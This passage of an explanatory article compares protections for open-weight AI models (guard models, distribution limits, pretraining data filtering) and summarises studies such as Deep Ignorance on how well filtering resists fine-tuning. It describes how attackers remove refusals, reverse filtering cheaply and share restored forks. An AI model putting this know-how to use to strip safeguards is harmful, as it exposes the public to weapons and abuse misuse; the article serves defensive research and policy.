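| Safer fork | People who choose it or get it through an application | Falls among them | Unchanged |
| Guard model | Users of applications that run one | Falls among them | Moves to other applications |
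| Distribution | People who look for models on a hub | Falls a little | Becomes less convenient |
| Filtered training data | Users of the original and all its forks | Mostly unchanged | Costs more if it needs specialist knowledge |

A guard model is probably a better use of effort than a fork for reducing accidental harm. It is easy to switch off, but Tse and colleagues expect it to prevent accidents and deter unsophisticated misuse. It can also reach many users through a single decision by an application's owner. If an application with 300,000 of Heron's users added a guard model that prevented 60% of accidents, it would avert 18 cases a year, more than twice as many as Ines's fork.

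Restrictions on distribution can target uncensored forks directly. Kapoor and colleagues think it is generally not feasible to stop the spread of image generators that run on a phone or laptop. But they think acting against the distribution of models tailored to make sexual images of people without their consent is feasible and justified. Hosts have removed some of these models, though copies often remain available elsewhere.

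Developers can also delay distribution. Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes GLM-5.3 and helped write Tse and colleagues' framework, first let vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and published the weights only after its safety evaluations. The delay gives defenders time to prepare, but it didn't prevent forks of GLM-5.3. By October 2026, Hugging Face was removing a version advertised for cyberattacks.

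Changing the upstream training is the only option in the table that affects every fork, including those whose makers oppose safeguards. Forks also inherit refusals, but their makers can remove those refusals in minutes. Adding knowledge that the model never learned is harder.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the main test of this idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several 6.9-billion-weight language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text without material related to biological weapons.

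O'Brien and colleagues' filter first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of specialist words, which were about 8% of the total. The stricter version removed all of them. In the other version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the last part of training and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then gave the models multiple-choice questions on biology relevant to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version that hid the choices from the model. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version. They performed as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects.

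The researchers imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of material filtered out of their training data. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, over ten times as long as models with protections added after training.

Another result, more important for ordinary forks, is that the filtered models still lacked knowledge of the dangerous subjects after O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned them on Wikipedia articles. The same harmless fine-tuning quickly undid a protection added after training. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own documents would therefore be less likely to weaken the protection from filtering by accident.

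#### What filtering can't do

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. An additional protection helped prevent this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied passage.

Filtering works better against detailed knowledge than against general tendencies such as toxic language. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory method, but not to insult someone or agree to a bad request. If they are right, filtering would do little to prevent fraud scripts, cruel role-play, or most of the accidents in the worked example.

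The experiment also tested only fairly small models that had no training as chatbots and knew less than competing models of their size. Dangerous knowledge may be harder to filter when it is closely tied to useful knowledge. Casper and colleagues give the example of attacking and defending computer networks.

#### How long does the protection last?

O'Brien and colleagues admit that 10,000 steps is not much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 can easily run more. They expect getting the data to be the real obstacle. Their attack used a ready-made collection from a project whose datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

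Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker with suitable data could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 in computing costs. They also tested filtering on protein language models, which learn to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences. Leaving viral proteins out of the training data made the models worse at tasks involving viruses but hardly affected other tasks. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored the lost ability for about $80 at most, with larger models costing more.

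Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, question whether the resistance came from the missing knowledge. They rewrote the weights of the filtered model from *Deep Ignorance* in a form that gives the same answers, and it then learned the dangerous material about as fast as the unfiltered model. The test was short, with three runs of 293 steps. On questions outside the training set, the filtered model still scored 54%, compared with 60% for the unfiltered model, but that gap could be chance. The result is a good reason to doubt the 10,000-step figure, but it doesn't show that filtering is useless.

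Other researchers are trying to strengthen data filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical texts out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, made the model worse at predicting some of the removed texts. This model, which had about a billion weights, needed 2.1 million tokens of fine-tuning to predict medical text as well as an unfiltered model. That was 20 times as much as a model with filtering alone needed, but still a tiny amount. Filtering alone delayed recovery by just 100,000 tokens here, so estimates of its strength vary enormously with the model and the test.

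Forks make these costs less of a deterrent. Whether restoring the knowledge costs $100 or, with the data included, $50,000, only one person has to pay. That person can publish the result for the other 99 attackers in the example to download free. A protection therefore has to deter the most capable person who is willing to share, not just the typical attacker.

#### Who loses from filtering?

A vaccine researcher may need some of the same biological knowledge as a weapons maker. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) proposes that developers of closed models offer a filtered version to the public and a complete one to trusted users. Its experiments suggest that a developer could add the missing material back fairly efficiently, without retraining from scratch. This is riskier with open weights, because one trusted user could leak the complete version.

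*The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that developers or governments could also use filtering to suppress information. Someone who filters a public dataset may affect other developers' models without those developers knowing. A fork's maker can remove a model's refusal to discuss a massacre, but if the training data contained no account of it, the maker would have to teach the model what happened. That may be practical, because histories of most massacres are easy to find. The effects of filtering are likely to last longest where the missing material is scarce, which is probably more often true of weapons research than of history.
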